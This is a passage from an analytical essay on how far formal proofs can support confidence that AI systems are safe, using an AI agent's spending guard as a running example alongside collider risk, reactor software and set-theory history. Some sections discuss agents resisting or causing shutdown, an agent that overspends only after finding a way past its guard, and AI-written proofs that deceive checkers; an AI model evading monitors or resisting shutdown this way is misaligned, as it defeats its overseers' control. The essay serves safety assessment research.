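| A somewhat less capable AI can already leave the inner sandbox | Developers anticipate every dangerous capability |
| Developers finish testing such an AI before trying a stronger one | Capabilities don't jump suddenly |
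| That AI leaves at once and presses the button | The AI really pursues the goal it was given |
| Developers then stop building stronger AI | Nobody strengthens the inner sandbox and carries on |

The proof is by contradiction. If developers had built a dangerous AI, they would earlier have tested a weaker one that could leave the inner sandbox. That weaker AI would have pressed the button, and the developers would have stopped before building the dangerous one.

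Nearly all the difficulty is in the assumptions. Conitzer wrote them out to show how hard it is to make the plan foolproof, and he warns that the plan should not give developers false confidence. He also considers the weaker claim that adding the shutdown goal to other safety measures never makes things worse. Even this claim needs an assumption, because an unexpectedly powerful AI might have been good for us if it had kept running.

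### An impossibility theorem and its definitions

Negative results also depend on assumptions, though these may be hidden in definitions. In *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence*, Panigrahy and Sharan (2025) prove that no AI system can be safe, trusted and generally intelligent at once. They define the three terms as follows:

- A system is safe if it never makes a false claim. It may answer "don't know".
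- People trust a system if they assume that it is safe.
- A system is an AGI if it has some chance of solving every problem that a human can provably solve.

The proof reuses the self-defeating program from Turing's argument, but lets the system A answer "don't know". In the simplest version, program G runs forever if A answers that G stops, and otherwise stops at once. If A is safe, it can't answer that G stops, because G would then run forever and the answer would be false. G therefore stops. A person who trusts A can prove this in a few lines, but A can never give the correct answer, so it isn't an AGI.

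The proof is correct, but its practical meaning depends on its definitions. Under them, a system that truthfully explains how to make a nerve agent is "safe" because it has made no false claim. The definitions also exclude from AGI a system that solves every problem in medicine and engineering but can't answer a question constructed around its own answer. People fail such questions too. If a program is built to do the opposite of whatever you say about whether it will stop, you can't answer correctly, though anyone watching can work out what will happen.

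Whether the conflict remains depends on how the definitions are changed. Allowing for uncertainty doesn't remove it, because Panigrahy and Sharan prove a similar limit for systems that give probabilities and need only be right about as often as they claim. But if an AGI only has to match people on problems that arise in ordinary work, G no longer counts against it. Panigrahy and Sharan accept that looser definitions could allow all three properties and still be useful in practice.

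### What a theorem with false assumptions can still show

Real humans aren't perfect judges, and a real oracle probably won't have the complete truth on its list, but a theorem about idealised agents can still help researchers decide what to change. Thornley (2024), in *The Shutdown Problem*, proves three theorems suggesting that agents which meet some innocent-looking conditions will often try to prevent or cause the pressing of their shutdown button, even at a cost to themselves. He argues that such theorems can guide the search for a solution, since a designer who wants a different result has to give up one of the conditions. One candidate is the condition that an agent can rank any two outcomes. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) argues for agents that can't always do so.

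Positive theorems are also useful when a small error in an assumption causes only a small error in the conclusion. Engineers rely on Newton's laws, which are not exactly true, because the errors are tiny at everyday speeds and physicists know how large they can be. The off-switch result partly has this property. If the human is wrong 2% of the time, waiting is worth 9.29 instead of 9.5, still well above 8.5.

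Other conclusions fail abruptly. Suppose a program minimises x² by repeatedly moving x downhill, much as developers train neural networks. A theorem shows that x approaches 0 if the steps are infinitely small. A real program uses some step size η, and each step multiplies x by 1 − 2η. With η = 0.1 the multiplier is 0.8, so x shrinks towards 0. With η = 1.1 it is −1.2, so x swings back and forth ever further from 0. The theorem's conclusion therefore holds for a real program only when η is below 1.

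A small error can also matter when the stakes are high. If the robot in the off-switch game underestimates the chance of the bad outcome by one percentage point, it overvalues acting by 0.3. If the bad outcome were −2,000,000 instead of −20, the same error would make it overvalue acting by about 20,000. Safety theorems are most needed for disasters of this kind, which also leave the least room for error in the agent's estimates.

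The forum post *Failure might imply existential catastrophe* suggests that only rigorous arguments may be able to show that a system stays safe even under adversarial pressure. It adds that the theorem's preconditions have to describe real systems well, which it calls a non-trivial assumption. Adversarial pressure makes that assumption harder to satisfy, as with the agent drawn to a seller whose fees the world model omits.

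Researchers can often find out how much a false assumption matters by replacing it with a variable and repeating the derivation. Replacing "the human is always right" with an error rate e showed that the robot defers to the human up to e = 0.095. Conitzer's first assumption can be relaxed in a similar way, because an inner sandbox that covers most dangerous capabilities may still catch an AI that develops one of the covered capabilities first. His last assumption can't be relaxed this way, because a single developer who continues after a shutdown can still build the dangerous AI.

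## How much confidence a proof can support

The guarantee on the agent's spending relies on logical axioms, a proof checker, a specification, a system model and a world model. Nobody can be certain of all five, so even a valid proof justifies only a credence in safety, meaning a degree of belief between 0 and 1.

### Adding up the doubts

Suppose the account is safe whenever all five hold. If it turns out to be unsafe, at least one of them must have failed. The chance of harm is therefore no greater than the chance of at least one failure, which can't exceed the sum of the separate chances. With failure probabilities f₁ to f₅, this gives:

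credence in safety ≥ 1 − (f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + f₄ + f₅)

The failure probabilities in the table are invented, and serve only to illustrate the arithmetic for one year's use of the guard.

| Assumption | Chance of failure | Credence in safety if that chance is halved |
|---|---|---|
| Logical axioms | 0.000001 | 0.9348 |
| Proof checker | 0.001 | 0.9350 |
| Specification | 0.05 | 0.9436 |
| System model | 0.02 | 0.9382 |
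| World model | 0.10 | 0.9534 |

The five assumptions' chances of failing add up to about 0.171, so the credence in safety is at least 0.829, however the failures are related. If the failures are independent, the chance that all five assumptions hold is 0.999999 × 0.999 × 0.95 × 0.98 × 0.90, or about 0.837. If failures tend to coincide, perhaps because one careless team did all the work, the chance can be as high as 0.90. This is because, when the separate probabilities are fixed, failures that coincide leave more cases in which nothing fails.

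A failed assumption doesn't always cause harm. A seller might add hidden fees in a year when the agent spends only 30 units. Let r be the chance that the account stays safe although at least one assumption has failed. The exact value is then:

credence in safety = P(all hold) + r × (1 − P(all hold))

If r is 0.6 and the failures are independent, this gives 0.837 + 0.6 × 0.163, or about 0.935. The last column of the table starts from this figure. Halving the world model's chance of failure adds nearly 0.02, whereas even a perfect checker would add only about 0.0003.

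Raising r from 0.6 to 0.8 brings the credence to 0.967, a larger gain than halving any single failure probability would give. The owner could raise r by asking the bank to put its own limit on the account, which would work even if the guard didn't. In practice, r differs between assumptions. The agent is more likely to overspend if it has acquired a second payment card than if the checker has a fault, because a fault in the checker doesn't change the guard's code, which may well be correct.

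### When the argument is less reliable than its answer

A small doubt about an argument matters most when the argument reports a tiny risk. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, imagine a report that puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. That is the chance if the report's argument is sound. Write X for the catastrophe, A for a sound argument and ¬A for a flawed one. The overall probability is then:

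P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | ¬A) × P(¬A)

If the argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and the catastrophe has a one in a thousand chance of happening if it is, then the risk from a flawed argument is one in a million. That is a thousand times the report's figure, so nearly all the risk comes from the possibility that the report is wrong.

A safety proof is the extreme case because it makes P(X | A) equal to 0. The remaining risk is the second product, which in the spending example is 0.4 × 0.163, or about 0.065.

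Ord and colleagues acknowledge that doubt about an argument can, in general, lower a risk estimate as well as raise it. But when an argument puts a risk at one in a billion, practically any other estimate is higher. They also apply this reasoning to their own paper. Even if there is a 90% chance that their argument is wrong and readers should take the report's figure at face value, the remaining 10% raises the estimate to about one in ten million.

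Their main example is the fear that a particle collider might destroy the Earth. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) opened at Brookhaven National Laboratory in the United States, physicists considered whether it could produce "strange matter" that would convert the planet into more of itself. One analysis, based on natural collisions in space, put the chance below 2 in a billion per year. If each of its roughly 30 steps had one chance in 10,000 of containing an error, the chance of at least one error was about 0.3%, over a million times the reported upper bound.

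The safety argument did turn out to have a flaw. It treated the survival of the Earth and other bodies as evidence that such collisions are harmless. When RHIC had been running for five years, Max Tegmark, who later co-wrote *Provably safe systems*, and Nick Bostrom pointed out that the Earth's survival is weak evidence, because nobody would be around to observe its destruction. Their corrected upper limit on the risk was one in a trillion per year, lower than the original, so in this case the flaw had not concealed a larger danger.

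Some people worried that the larger collider, at CERN in Geneva, would create black holes. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that a physicist who co-wrote its safety analysis spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰. If the reasoning behind that number had only a one-in-a-million chance of being wrong, and an error in it left a one-in-a-million chance of disaster, the risk would be 10⁻¹², at least 10²⁸ times larger.

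Ord and colleagues calculated that if the safety argument had one chance in 10,000 of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15% to keep expected deaths below 1,000. They thought this too bold to assume without further argument, but admitted that nobody has much idea of the true value. This is the weakest part of their case. A flawed argument for safety only returns us to what we had reason to believe without it, which people disagree about, and is not itself evidence of danger.

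The safety analysis for CERN contains a partial remedy, which is to give three arguments for safety. The first is that black holes would decay. If they didn't, they would lose their electric charge only under implausible physics. If they were both stable and neutral, the fast-growing ones would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. A disaster would require all three to fail. Someone verifying the guard could likewise add a second argument for safety that doesn't rely on the same world model.

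### How often published arguments are wrong

Ord and colleagues take most of their error rates from medicine. Journals had retracted about 6 in 100,000 papers in a large biomedical database, and a statistical model estimated that the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal were scrutinized as closely as the leading ones. Hospital staff get about 1–2% of drug doses wrong. These figures are a poor guide to how often proofs are wrong, and retraction rates leave out errors that nobody notices.

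Most of the evidence on how often mathematical proofs are wrong is anecdotal. *Mathematics in the Age of the Turing Machine* (2013) cites Ralph Boas, a former editor of the journal *Mathematical Reviews*, who said that proofs are wrong "half the time". *The Existential Risk of Math Errors*, an essay that collects such reports, also mentions one mathematician's guess of a third and another's of 1%.

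Rivin (2025), in *From Euler to Today*, tried to measure the error rate by having language models check tens of thousands of papers. The reported rates range from 3.6% in geometric topology to 13.6% in a category that includes historical works. I would put little weight on these numbers, because the paper reports no human audit and gives the error rate in category theory as 0% in one place and 6.1% in another. In *To Err Is Human* (2025), experts checked a similar tool and confirmed 263 of the 316 mistakes it had flagged in 60 papers about AI. About one flag in six was unconfirmed, and the tool can also miss real mistakes.

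There is more agreement that a flawed proof usually has a true conclusion. Boas thought most results were right even when their proofs were wrong. Olga Taussky-Todd spent three years correcting David Hilbert's collected papers and could repair all of them without major changes to the theorems, except a late attempt on a famous problem about infinite sets. *PaperFormalizer* (2026), which describes a system for translating papers into Lean, reports that the gaps found this way usually don't affect the main conclusions. But mathematicians accepted and generalised a false theorem from 1937 before Bing refuted it with a counterexample in 1948. Brent (2021), in *Some instructive mathematical errors*, found a false result in a refereed journal that had already led at least one other author into error.

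In the spending example's terms, r is high for theorems and probably lower for claims that a new program is safe. Mathematicians mostly try to prove statements they already have good reason to believe, whereas a new program usually contains bugs. In a passage the essay quotes, the mathematician Vaughan Jones recalls being convinced some twenty times while debugging that his program was correct, and being wrong every time. A flawed safety proof is therefore more likely than a flawed proof of a theorem to have a false conclusion, unless someone has already tested the program thoroughly.

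Machine checking makes flawed proofs much rarer. *Explanations, Prompts, and Formalizations* (2026) argues that mathematicians who use language models should supply a formal version of their results, because it is far more likely to be correct than a long and novel informal argument. But much of a safety guarantee remains informal, including the case that the world model is adequate, and that part is still subject to the error rates of ordinary arguments. Those rates may even rise as language models write more of it. *K2-Horizon* (2026) notes that models make few surface mistakes, so a text can read well and still contain a fundamental flaw that takes an expert a long time to find.

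### Software that may be perfect

Engineers can combine a proof with a failure rate. The protection system of Britain's Sizewell B nuclear power station has two channels, either of which can shut down the reactor. The primary channel runs about 100,000 lines of software, too many for anyone to claim it has no faults, so it was required to fail at most once per thousand demands. The secondary channel is simple, hard-wired circuitry that might have no design faults.

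Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, call such a channel "possibly perfect". A perfect channel never fails. A formal proof that a program meets its specification is evidence of perfection but doesn't establish it, because the specification can be wrong.

As with two proof checkers, one can't simply multiply the failure rates of two ordinary channels, because a demand that is hard for one is often hard for the other. Littlewood and Rushby avoid this problem by comparing a failure of channel A with an imperfection in channel B:

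1. The system fails only if A fails and B is imperfect.
2. Assume the worst, that an imperfect B fails whenever A does.
3. Whether B is imperfect is a fact about B as a whole. It doesn't vary from one demand to the next, so it gives no information about whether A will fail on this one.
4. The chance that the system fails on a given demand is therefore at most P(A fails) × P(B is imperfect).

The calculation leaves out faults that affect both channels, such as a safety requirement that everyone misunderstood. Littlewood and Rushby add a probability C for these, so the bound becomes C + P(A fails) × P(B is imperfect). With what they consider conservative values of 10⁻⁵ for C, 10⁻³ for P(A fails) and 10⁻² for P(B is imperfect), the result is 2 × 10⁻⁵. Reducing both channels' probabilities to 10⁻⁴ would lower the product to 10⁻⁸, but C would keep the total at about 10⁻⁵.

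Assessors don't know the two probabilities exactly, and doubts about one may be correlated with doubts about the other. *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, by Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, treats this as a problem the product bound leaves open. One answer, from Littlewood and Povyakalo, is to multiply the two claimed bounds and add the doubts about them. If an assessor is 95% confident that A's failure probability is below 10⁻⁴ and 90% confident that B's chance of imperfection is below 10⁻⁴, she can be at least 85% confident that the system's failure probability is below 10⁻⁸.

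An agent and its spending guard resemble two such channels, but step 3 fails if the agent can read the guard's code. The method was designed for reactors, which don't look for faults in their protection systems, whereas an agent might. Suppose that in tests the agent tries to overspend on one task in a thousand, and that the guard has a 1% chance of being imperfect. Ignoring shared faults, the method predicts that the account would overspend on at most one task in 100,000. But if the agent tries to overspend only when it has found a way past the guard, its attempts depend on the guard being imperfect. The chance of overspending could then be as high as 1%, a thousand times the calculated figure.

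### What tests add to a proof

*Software Verification and System Assurance* (Rushby, 2009) says that testing can establish failure rates down to about 1 in 10,000, provided that the test cases occur as often as they would in real use. Regulators expect catastrophic aircraft failures to occur less than once in a billion hours, and confirming that by testing could take 114,000 years.

A proof changes what the same tests can show. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an assessor who has seen the guard's proof gives it a 0.9 chance of being perfect. If it is imperfect, it mishandles one request in a thousand. Testers then try 5,000 typical requests and find no failure. An imperfect guard would pass all of them with probability 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.0067. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the guard is imperfect falls from 0.1 to

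0.1 × 0.0067 / (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.0067) ≈ 0.0007

If an imperfect guard would mishandle only one request in a million, it would pass the tests about 99.5% of the time, so the chance that a guard is imperfect would stay just under 0.1 even after it passed. Tests are good at ruling out common faults but nearly useless against rare ones. A proof rules out both, as far as its assumptions hold.

The difference grows with use. If all we know is that a guard fails once in 10,000 requests, it is almost certain to fail at least once in a million, but a guard with a 0.9 chance of being perfect has at least a 0.9 chance of never failing, however many requests it receives. *Conservative claims for the probability of perfection of a software-based system* gives lifetime freedom from failure as one reason to assess the probability of perfection, and uses the operating record of earlier, similar systems to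 support claims about it.

Even a weak claim of perfection is useful. If tests suggest that an imperfect program would fail once in 10,000 requests, and the program has a 10% chance of being imperfect, its overall failure probability is one in 100,000. In the slides for *What Does V&V Achieve?* (2010), Rushby points out that usual practice treats the chance of imperfection as 1, so any lower value reduces the estimated failure probability.

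Tests also run the real program on the real machine, so they can catch mistakes in the system model, such as the overflow on the 8-bit chip. Rushby therefore wants engineers to test verified software thoroughly too. A single failure in the final tests refutes the claim of perfection and shows that something the proof relied on was false.

### Proofs within a safety case

Regulators of aircraft and nuclear power stations often want to see these different kinds of evidence in one document, called a safety case. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. Its writers usually break a main claim into smaller ones, explain why the smaller claims support it, and give evidence for each.

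For the guard, the main claim might be that the owner will lose no more than 100 units in a year. The Lean proof is the evidence for one smaller claim, that recorded spending never exceeds 100. The proof can't support the claims that the record covers everything the owner cares about, that the chip adds correctly, or that money leaves only through the guard. For these, the safety case might cite a review of the specification, test results and a letter from the bank.

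Rushby suggests how an assessor might rank three doubts about a verification. The biggest is that someone formalised the requirements or assumptions incorrectly. Gaps between the formal model and the running system come next, and a faulty proof tool is "a distant third". With enough care, he thinks, an assessor could justify putting the chance of each of the first two problems at about 1 in 10,000 and the third at 1 in 100,000. These figures leave out the risk that people misunderstood what the system needed to do. Rushby considers such misunderstandings the main cause of failure in safety-critical systems, but he assigns them to the wider safety case.

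The ranking is more convincing than the numbers. Rushby based the ranking on personal experience, but three years later he and Littlewood wrote that nobody had experience in assessing probabilities of imperfection. His low figure for the proof tool also suited a time when, as far as he knew, no false result from a major verifier had ever reached wider use. It looks optimistic for proofs written by AI models, which have since found several ways to deceive checkers. Still, his approach is a sensible reply to Fetzer, because it requires engineers only to reduce their doubts about a proof to a level that suits the stakes, not to eliminate them.

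*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) explains that the traditional safety case suits AI systems poorly because it assumes a fixed design with known ways of failing. Developers discover what a large model can do only after training it, and its supplier may change it without telling its users. There may also be no correct answers to test against, so a safety case may have to argue that the system is no worse than whatever it replaces. Lee and colleagues propose reusable templates for such arguments, in which formal methods are one of seven families of evidence.

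The guard's proof holds for any agent, so it remains valid when the supplier replaces the model. But the claim about the second payment card might no longer hold after the update, because a more capable agent may find ways to pay that the old one missed.

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) proposes assigning a probability to a safety case's main claim. That claim is typically that deploying a system poses no unacceptable risk, and decision-makers need to know how likely it is to be true. The paper applies an existing framework, Assurance 2.0, to the argument that a model cannot help much with cyberattacks. The framework requires the argument to be logically sound and complete, and the people making it to state their confidence as a probability. This probability would help developers see which doubts matter most and when they have done enough work. However, it is only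 as good as the judgements behind it, and a figure such as 0.935 can easily look more precise than those judgements are.

Evidence also goes out of date. *Ceci n'est pas une pipe* (Alglave and Cousot, 2026) gives the example of an AI agent that helps a woman renew her passport. The agent checks her draft application and records that it is ready. She then edits a required field. The record is still true of the old draft, but it doesn't justify submitting the new one. In the paper's framework, the agent may rely on a claim only if the evidence for it is current and the agent has authority to act on it. The paper proves that a system which enforces these checks obeys its policy if the checks are strict enough and the records are accurate. The framework does not verify the policy or the knowledge of the world, both of which the people who deploy the system must supply.

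Alglave and Cousot also prove a limit on such checks. A guard observes only part of the world, so it can accept exactly the right actions only if situations it can't distinguish call for the same decision. The cautious spending guard can't distinguish a seller who adds hidden fees from one who doesn't, so it has to block some affordable purchases.

The same idea applies to the guard's own safety case. The Lean proof remains valid, but the bank's letter only describes the account on the day the bank wrote it, so the owner should ask for a new letter every year.

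## What a surprising conclusion does to confidence in the axioms

A proof whose conclusion is hard to believe can change its assumptions' chances of failure, which the previous section treated as fixed. Suppose a system's owner trusts every assumption of a guarantee but has strong evidence that the system is unsafe. Someone then proves that the assumptions imply safety. The owner can either accept that the system is safe or decide that an assumption is probably false. Readers of the Collatz "disproof" reasoned in the second way when they doubted the checker instead of the conjecture.

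### Removing one case out of four

Let A be the claim that all the assumptions hold, and S the claim that the system is safe. Before she sees the proof, the owner divides her credence among four cases:

| | Safe | Not safe |
|---|---|---|
| All assumptions hold | x | y |
| Some assumption fails | z | w |

From the proof she learns "if A then S", which excludes the case with credence y. She doesn't need to be sure that the checker works, because A already includes its soundness. She sets y to 0 and divides the other three credences by 1 − y, so that they again add up to 1:

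- new P(S) = (x + z)/(1 − y) = P(S)/(1 − y)
- new P(A) = x/(1 − y)

Since 1 − y is at most 1, her credence in safety never falls. Multiplying the old P(A), which is x + y, by 1 − y gives x + y(1 − P(A)). This is at least x, so her new credence in the assumptions, x/(1 − y), is never higher than the old P(A).

Eva, Hartmann and Rafiee Rad (2019), in *Learning From Conditionals*, credit this result to Popper and Miller (1983) and explain why it is reasonable. The proof rules out some of the ways A could have been true. Believing A now also commits the owner to S, so A has more ways to be wrong.

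### The same proof from two starting points

As an invented example, suppose that before seeing the proof, two owners each give the assumptions a credence of 0.9 and treat A and S as independent. One thinks the system is almost certainly unsafe, and the other thinks it is probably safe.

| P(S) before | x | y | P(S) after | P(A) after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.045 | 0.855 | 0.34 | 0.31 |
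| 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.09 | 0.99 | 0.89 |

The first owner becomes much more confident that the system is safe and much less confident in the assumptions, but still thinks it more likely than not that the system is unsafe and an assumption has failed. The second owner also becomes more confident that the system is safe, but barely less confident in the assumptions.

The pattern is easier to see in odds, the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. When A and S start out independent, the proof divides the odds on S by the probability that an assumption fails. Here that probability is 0.1, so the odds on S become ten times larger, rising from 1/19 to 10/19 for the first owner and from 9 to 90 for the second. The proof also multiplies the odds on A by P(S) before the proof, so they fall from 9 to 0.45 for the first owner but only to 8.1 for the second.

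The formula from the previous section, P(all hold) + r × (1 − P(all hold)), still works for the first owner if she uses her new credence in the assumptions, 0.31. With r = 0.05, it gives 0.31 + 0.05 × 0.69, or about 0.34. She can't infer that the system is at least 90% likely to be safe from her earlier credence of 0.9, because she chose that figure before she knew what the assumptions implied.

Whether the assumptions and safety are independent makes little difference to the result. Suppose that before seeing the proof, a reader gives the assumptions a probability P(A) of 0.9 and safety a probability P(S) of 0.05. The probability x that both hold can then be anything from 0 to 0.05. For any x in that range, accepting the proof that the assumptions imply safety lowers her credence in the assumptions to one third or less and raises her credence in safety to between one third and one half.

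### Which assumption takes the blame

Suppose a bank statement now shows that the account has lost 104 units. At least one assumption must have failed. Using the invented figures from the previous section, the chance of this was about 0.163. If the failures are independent and the owner learns nothing else, she divides each assumption's chance of failure by 0.163, which makes it about six times larger:

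| Assumption | Chance of failure before | Chance of failure after |
|---|---|---|
| Logical axioms | 0.000001 | 0.000006 |
| Proof checker | 0.001 | 0.006 |
| Specification | 0.05 | 0.31 |
| System model | 0.02 | 0.12 |
| World model | 0.10 | 0.61 |

The new figures add up to more than 1 because several assumptions can fail together. Most of her doubt now falls on the assumption she trusted least, and she still has almost no reason to doubt arithmetic.

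In practice, she also learns from how the system failed. Hidden fees would explain missing money very well, but a fault in the proof checker would explain it badly, because such a fault doesn't remove money. How much she should blame an assumption therefore depends on how doubtful it already was and on how strongly its failure would have led her to expect the result. A theorem about whole numbers involves no world model, so if one turns out to be false, she has much more reason to suspect the checker and the statement.

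### Russell's paradox

In 1901, Bertrand Russell found a contradiction in the assumption that every property defines a set. Gottlob Frege had relied on this assumption in trying to derive arithmetic from logic. Let R be the set of all sets that are not members of themselves. If R is a member of itself, it doesn't meet the condition for membership in R, so it is not a member. If R is not a member of itself, it meets the condition, so it is a member.

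Frege's assumptions therefore imply a contradiction, which is the extreme case of a surprising conclusion. A contradiction has probability 0, so x is 0, and the new P(A) is 0 however much one trusted the assumptions before.

Even so, the contradiction doesn't show which assumption to give up. Russell sorted objects into levels, called types, so that no set could be a member of itself. Ernst Zermelo's 1908 axioms instead let a property pick out only members of a set that already exists, and no set contains every set, so R never arises. Both repairs block the paradox, and mathematicians still use both. Lean's type theory descends from Russell's approach, and standard set theory from Zermelo's.

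### Zermelo and the axiom of choice

Zermelo had already caused a dispute over well-orderings. A well-ordering of a set is an order in which every non-empty part of the set has a first element. The usual order of the whole numbers is a well-ordering, but the usual order of the real numbers isn't, because there is no smallest real number greater than 0. Georg Cantor, the founder of set theory, believed that every set has a well-ordering. *100 years of Zermelo’s* recounts that Cantor first called this a law of thought, then tried to prove it in the 1890s and failed.

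In 1904, Zermelo proved it in three pages. In outline, his argument runs as follows:

1. For every non-empty part of a set M, choose one element of that part and call it distinguished.
2. Start with the distinguished element of M. Follow it with the distinguished element of what remains, and so on, continuing past infinity if necessary.
3. Any two well-orderings built in this way agree as far as the shorter one goes, so together they form a single longest one.
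4. If the longest one left anything out, the distinguished element of the remainder would extend it, which is a contradiction. It therefore includes all of M.

The first step uses what Zermelo later called the axiom of choice, that for any collection of non-empty sets there is a way to pick one element from each. Sometimes there is an obvious rule for picking, such as taking the smaller number from each pair of real numbers. But if each pair consists of two arbitrary sets of real numbers, there is no obvious rule.

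French mathematicians argued about Zermelo's proof in letters published as *Cinq lettres sur la théorie des ensembles* (Hadamard, 1905). Henri Lebesgue accepted the conditional that if one can choose an element from each nonempty subset of a set, one can well-order the set. But he thought those choices seemed easy only for sets that one already knew how to well-order. Zermelo had reduced all the difficulties of well-ordering to a single one at the start, and Lebesgue thought this might only show how great that one was. René Baire thought that Zermelo had hidden the problem inside a larger one.

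Jacques Hadamard accepted the axioms and therefore the conclusion. He agreed that nobody could describe the required choices, at least for the time being, but he thought that whether something exists is a separate question from whether anyone can describe it. In his second letter, he attributed the dispute to two different conceptions of mathematics.

Zermelo's critics disagreed about which assumption to blame. *Set Theory Jottings 5. Zermelo to the Rescue! (Part 1)* (2025) sorts their objections into three kinds. Some critics feared that the argument came too close to a known paradox about the largest ordinal number. Others objected to "impredicative" definitions, which define an object by referring to a collection that contains it. A third group rejected the axiom of choice.

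The example fits the calculation only in part. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Axiom of Choice*, the chief objection was that the axiom asserts the possibility of choices without indicating how to make them. Someone could raise this objection to the axiom without finding the conclusion surprising. But the proof drew attention to the axiom and gave anyone who doubted that the real numbers have a well-ordering a strong reason to be less confident in it. The proof gave little such reason to those who already believed the conclusion, as Cantor did.

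Zermelo replied in 1908 by listing all the assumptions his proof needed. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this was the first explicit set of axioms for set theory. In 1924, Stefan Banach and Alfred Tarski used the axiom of choice to prove a more startling result, that a solid ball can be divided into finitely many pieces and reassembled into two balls of the original size. Most mathematicians still kept the axiom, because many important theorems depend on it. In the 1930s, Kurt Gödel proved that adding it to the other axioms creates no contradiction unless they already contain one. *A Gentle Introduction to the Axiom of Choice* (2025) still describes the axiom's non-constructive nature and a seemingly paradoxical consequence as common objections, and gives three kinds of reasons to keep using it.

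As an earlier section showed, a claim that a program never commits a violation is true if the theory that proves it is consistent. Suppose someone proves such a claim in set theory with the axiom of choice. Gödel showed that if the other axioms are consistent, they remain consistent when the axiom of choice is added. A critic who rejects the axiom of choice but thinks the others are consistent must therefore still accept the claim, even though the axiom also implies that one ball can be divided and reassembled into two.

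### Moore's argument

The philosopher G. E. Moore defended the backward use of arguments in general. A sceptic might argue that you don't know you have hands, because you can't rule out that you are dreaming. Moore replied that he was more certain of having hands than of any premise in such an argument. David Lewis later called beliefs like this Moorean facts, which he defined as things we know better than the premises of any philosophical argument to the contrary (reported in Kelly, 2005, *Moorean Facts and Belief Revision, or Can the Skeptic Win?*).

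The updating rule supports Moore if his starting credences are reasonable. Suppose he has a credence of 0.9999 that he knows he has hands and 0.9 in the sceptic's premises, and treats the two as independent. When he sees that the premises contradict his belief, his credence in the belief falls only to 0.999, while his credence in the premises falls below 0.001.

Critics question the starting credences. *Why Philosophy Can Overturn Common Sense* disputes that common-sense beliefs are more plausible than philosophical claims, and opposes Kelly's view that judgements about particular cases should override conflicting general principles. Pickavance (2011) argues in *Skeptics Can Win (But Almost Never Will)* that Kelly's case against the sceptic fails. Guillon defends common sense by combining Moore's argument with the idea that any inquiry has to start from existing beliefs.

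Kelly asks when it is reasonable to resist a seemingly flawless argument and when it is only dogmatic. For a safety proof, the answer depends largely on what the resistance is based on. An owner whose bank statement shows 104 units missing has something close to a Moorean fact, and no theorem should persuade her that the account stayed within its limit. A programmer who "just knows" that the guard is unsafe has a much weaker case unless he can point to evidence, and so does a developer who "just knows" that it is safe and dismisses a proof that it isn't.

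### Why an ideal reasoner learns nothing from a proof

The calculation so far conflicts with the standard rules of probability. Since A implies S, the case "A and not S" is logically impossible, and the rules require an impossible case to have probability 0. An ideal Bayesian, who always follows those rules, would have set y = 0 from the start. She would already know every logical consequence of her beliefs, which philosophers call logical omniscience, so she could not learn anything from a proof.

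In 1967, Ian Hacking questioned the usual argument for such a demanding rule, which is that someone with inconsistent credences will accept a set of bets certain to lose money. But if nobody has found the proof, a bookmaker doesn't know which bets to offer either. Hacking suggested that a person has to be certain of a logical truth only if she knows it to be one. On this view, y can reasonably be 0.855 before the proof and 0 afterwards.

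*Old Evidence and Logical Omniscience in Bayesian Confirmation Theory* (Garber, 1983) developed a similar idea in response to a puzzle about science. Albert Einstein's theory of gravity gained support in 1915 because it explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit that astronomers had known about for decades. Yet updating on a fact that everyone already knows should not change anyone's confidence in a theory. One answer is that scientists learned that the theory implies the fact. Garber therefore treated this implication as a separate proposition with its own probability. Later philosophers accepted the general idea but criticised how he developed it.

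The same thing can happen in the guard example. Suppose the owner discovers that her world model implies the exact closing balance on each of last year's bank statements. This discovery should make her trust the model more, even though she has already seen the statements. The simple updating rule can't produce that increase in trust, because it never raises P(A).

With Garber's approach, the owner updates on discovering the proof. The simple rule becomes a special case, which is correct if she was equally likely to come across a proof in each of the three remaining cases. That may not be true. For example, a careful team is more likely both to get its assumptions right and to finish a proof.

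For the first owner, x = 0.045, z = 0.005 and w = 0.095. If a proof is 20 times as likely to appear when the assumptions hold and the system is safe as in either of the other two cases, we multiply x by 20 to get 0.9, and the three numbers add up to 1. Her credence in the assumptions stays at 0.9, and her credence in safety rises to 0.905 instead of 0.34. But her credence in safety can fall if a proof is more likely to appear for an unsafe system, as the next section explains.

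Researchers have since developed more complete theories of uncertainty about mathematics, including the logical inductors described earlier. These theories make it reasonable to say that the Riemann Hypothesis was 90% likely before the proof, though in practice they can't be used to calculate that number.

### Judy Benjamin and guarantees that allow for failure

Some guarantees only bound the probability of harm, so the owner learns "if A, then almost certainly S". She can't update by removing a case, because all four remain possible. Bas van Fraassen's Judy Benjamin problem, from 1981, is the best-known test of how to update in this situation.

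Judy is a soldier lost in a region with a Red and a Blue half, each divided into a Headquarters area and a Second Company area. She gives each of the four quarters a probability of 1/4. She then learns by radio that if she is in the Red half, the odds are 3 to 1 that she is in the Second Company area. Most people think she should still give Red a probability of 1/2, because the message contains no information about which half she is in.

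A popular rule is to make the smallest change that fits the new information, as measured by relative entropy. If P is the old probability of a case and Q the new one, relative entropy is the sum of Q × log(Q/P) over all cases. But this rule lowers the probability of Red to about 0.47. *Probability Update* (2013) notes that none of the rules van Fraassen considered matches most people's intuition. According to *Updating Probabilities* (2014), ordinary updating can give the intuitive answer if the space of possibilities also includes the messages Judy might have received.

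Eva and colleagues reverse the roles of P and Q in the measure, which leaves the probability of Red at 1/2. They argue that only this version both agrees with standard updating rules and minimises the inaccuracy a person should expect in her new beliefs.

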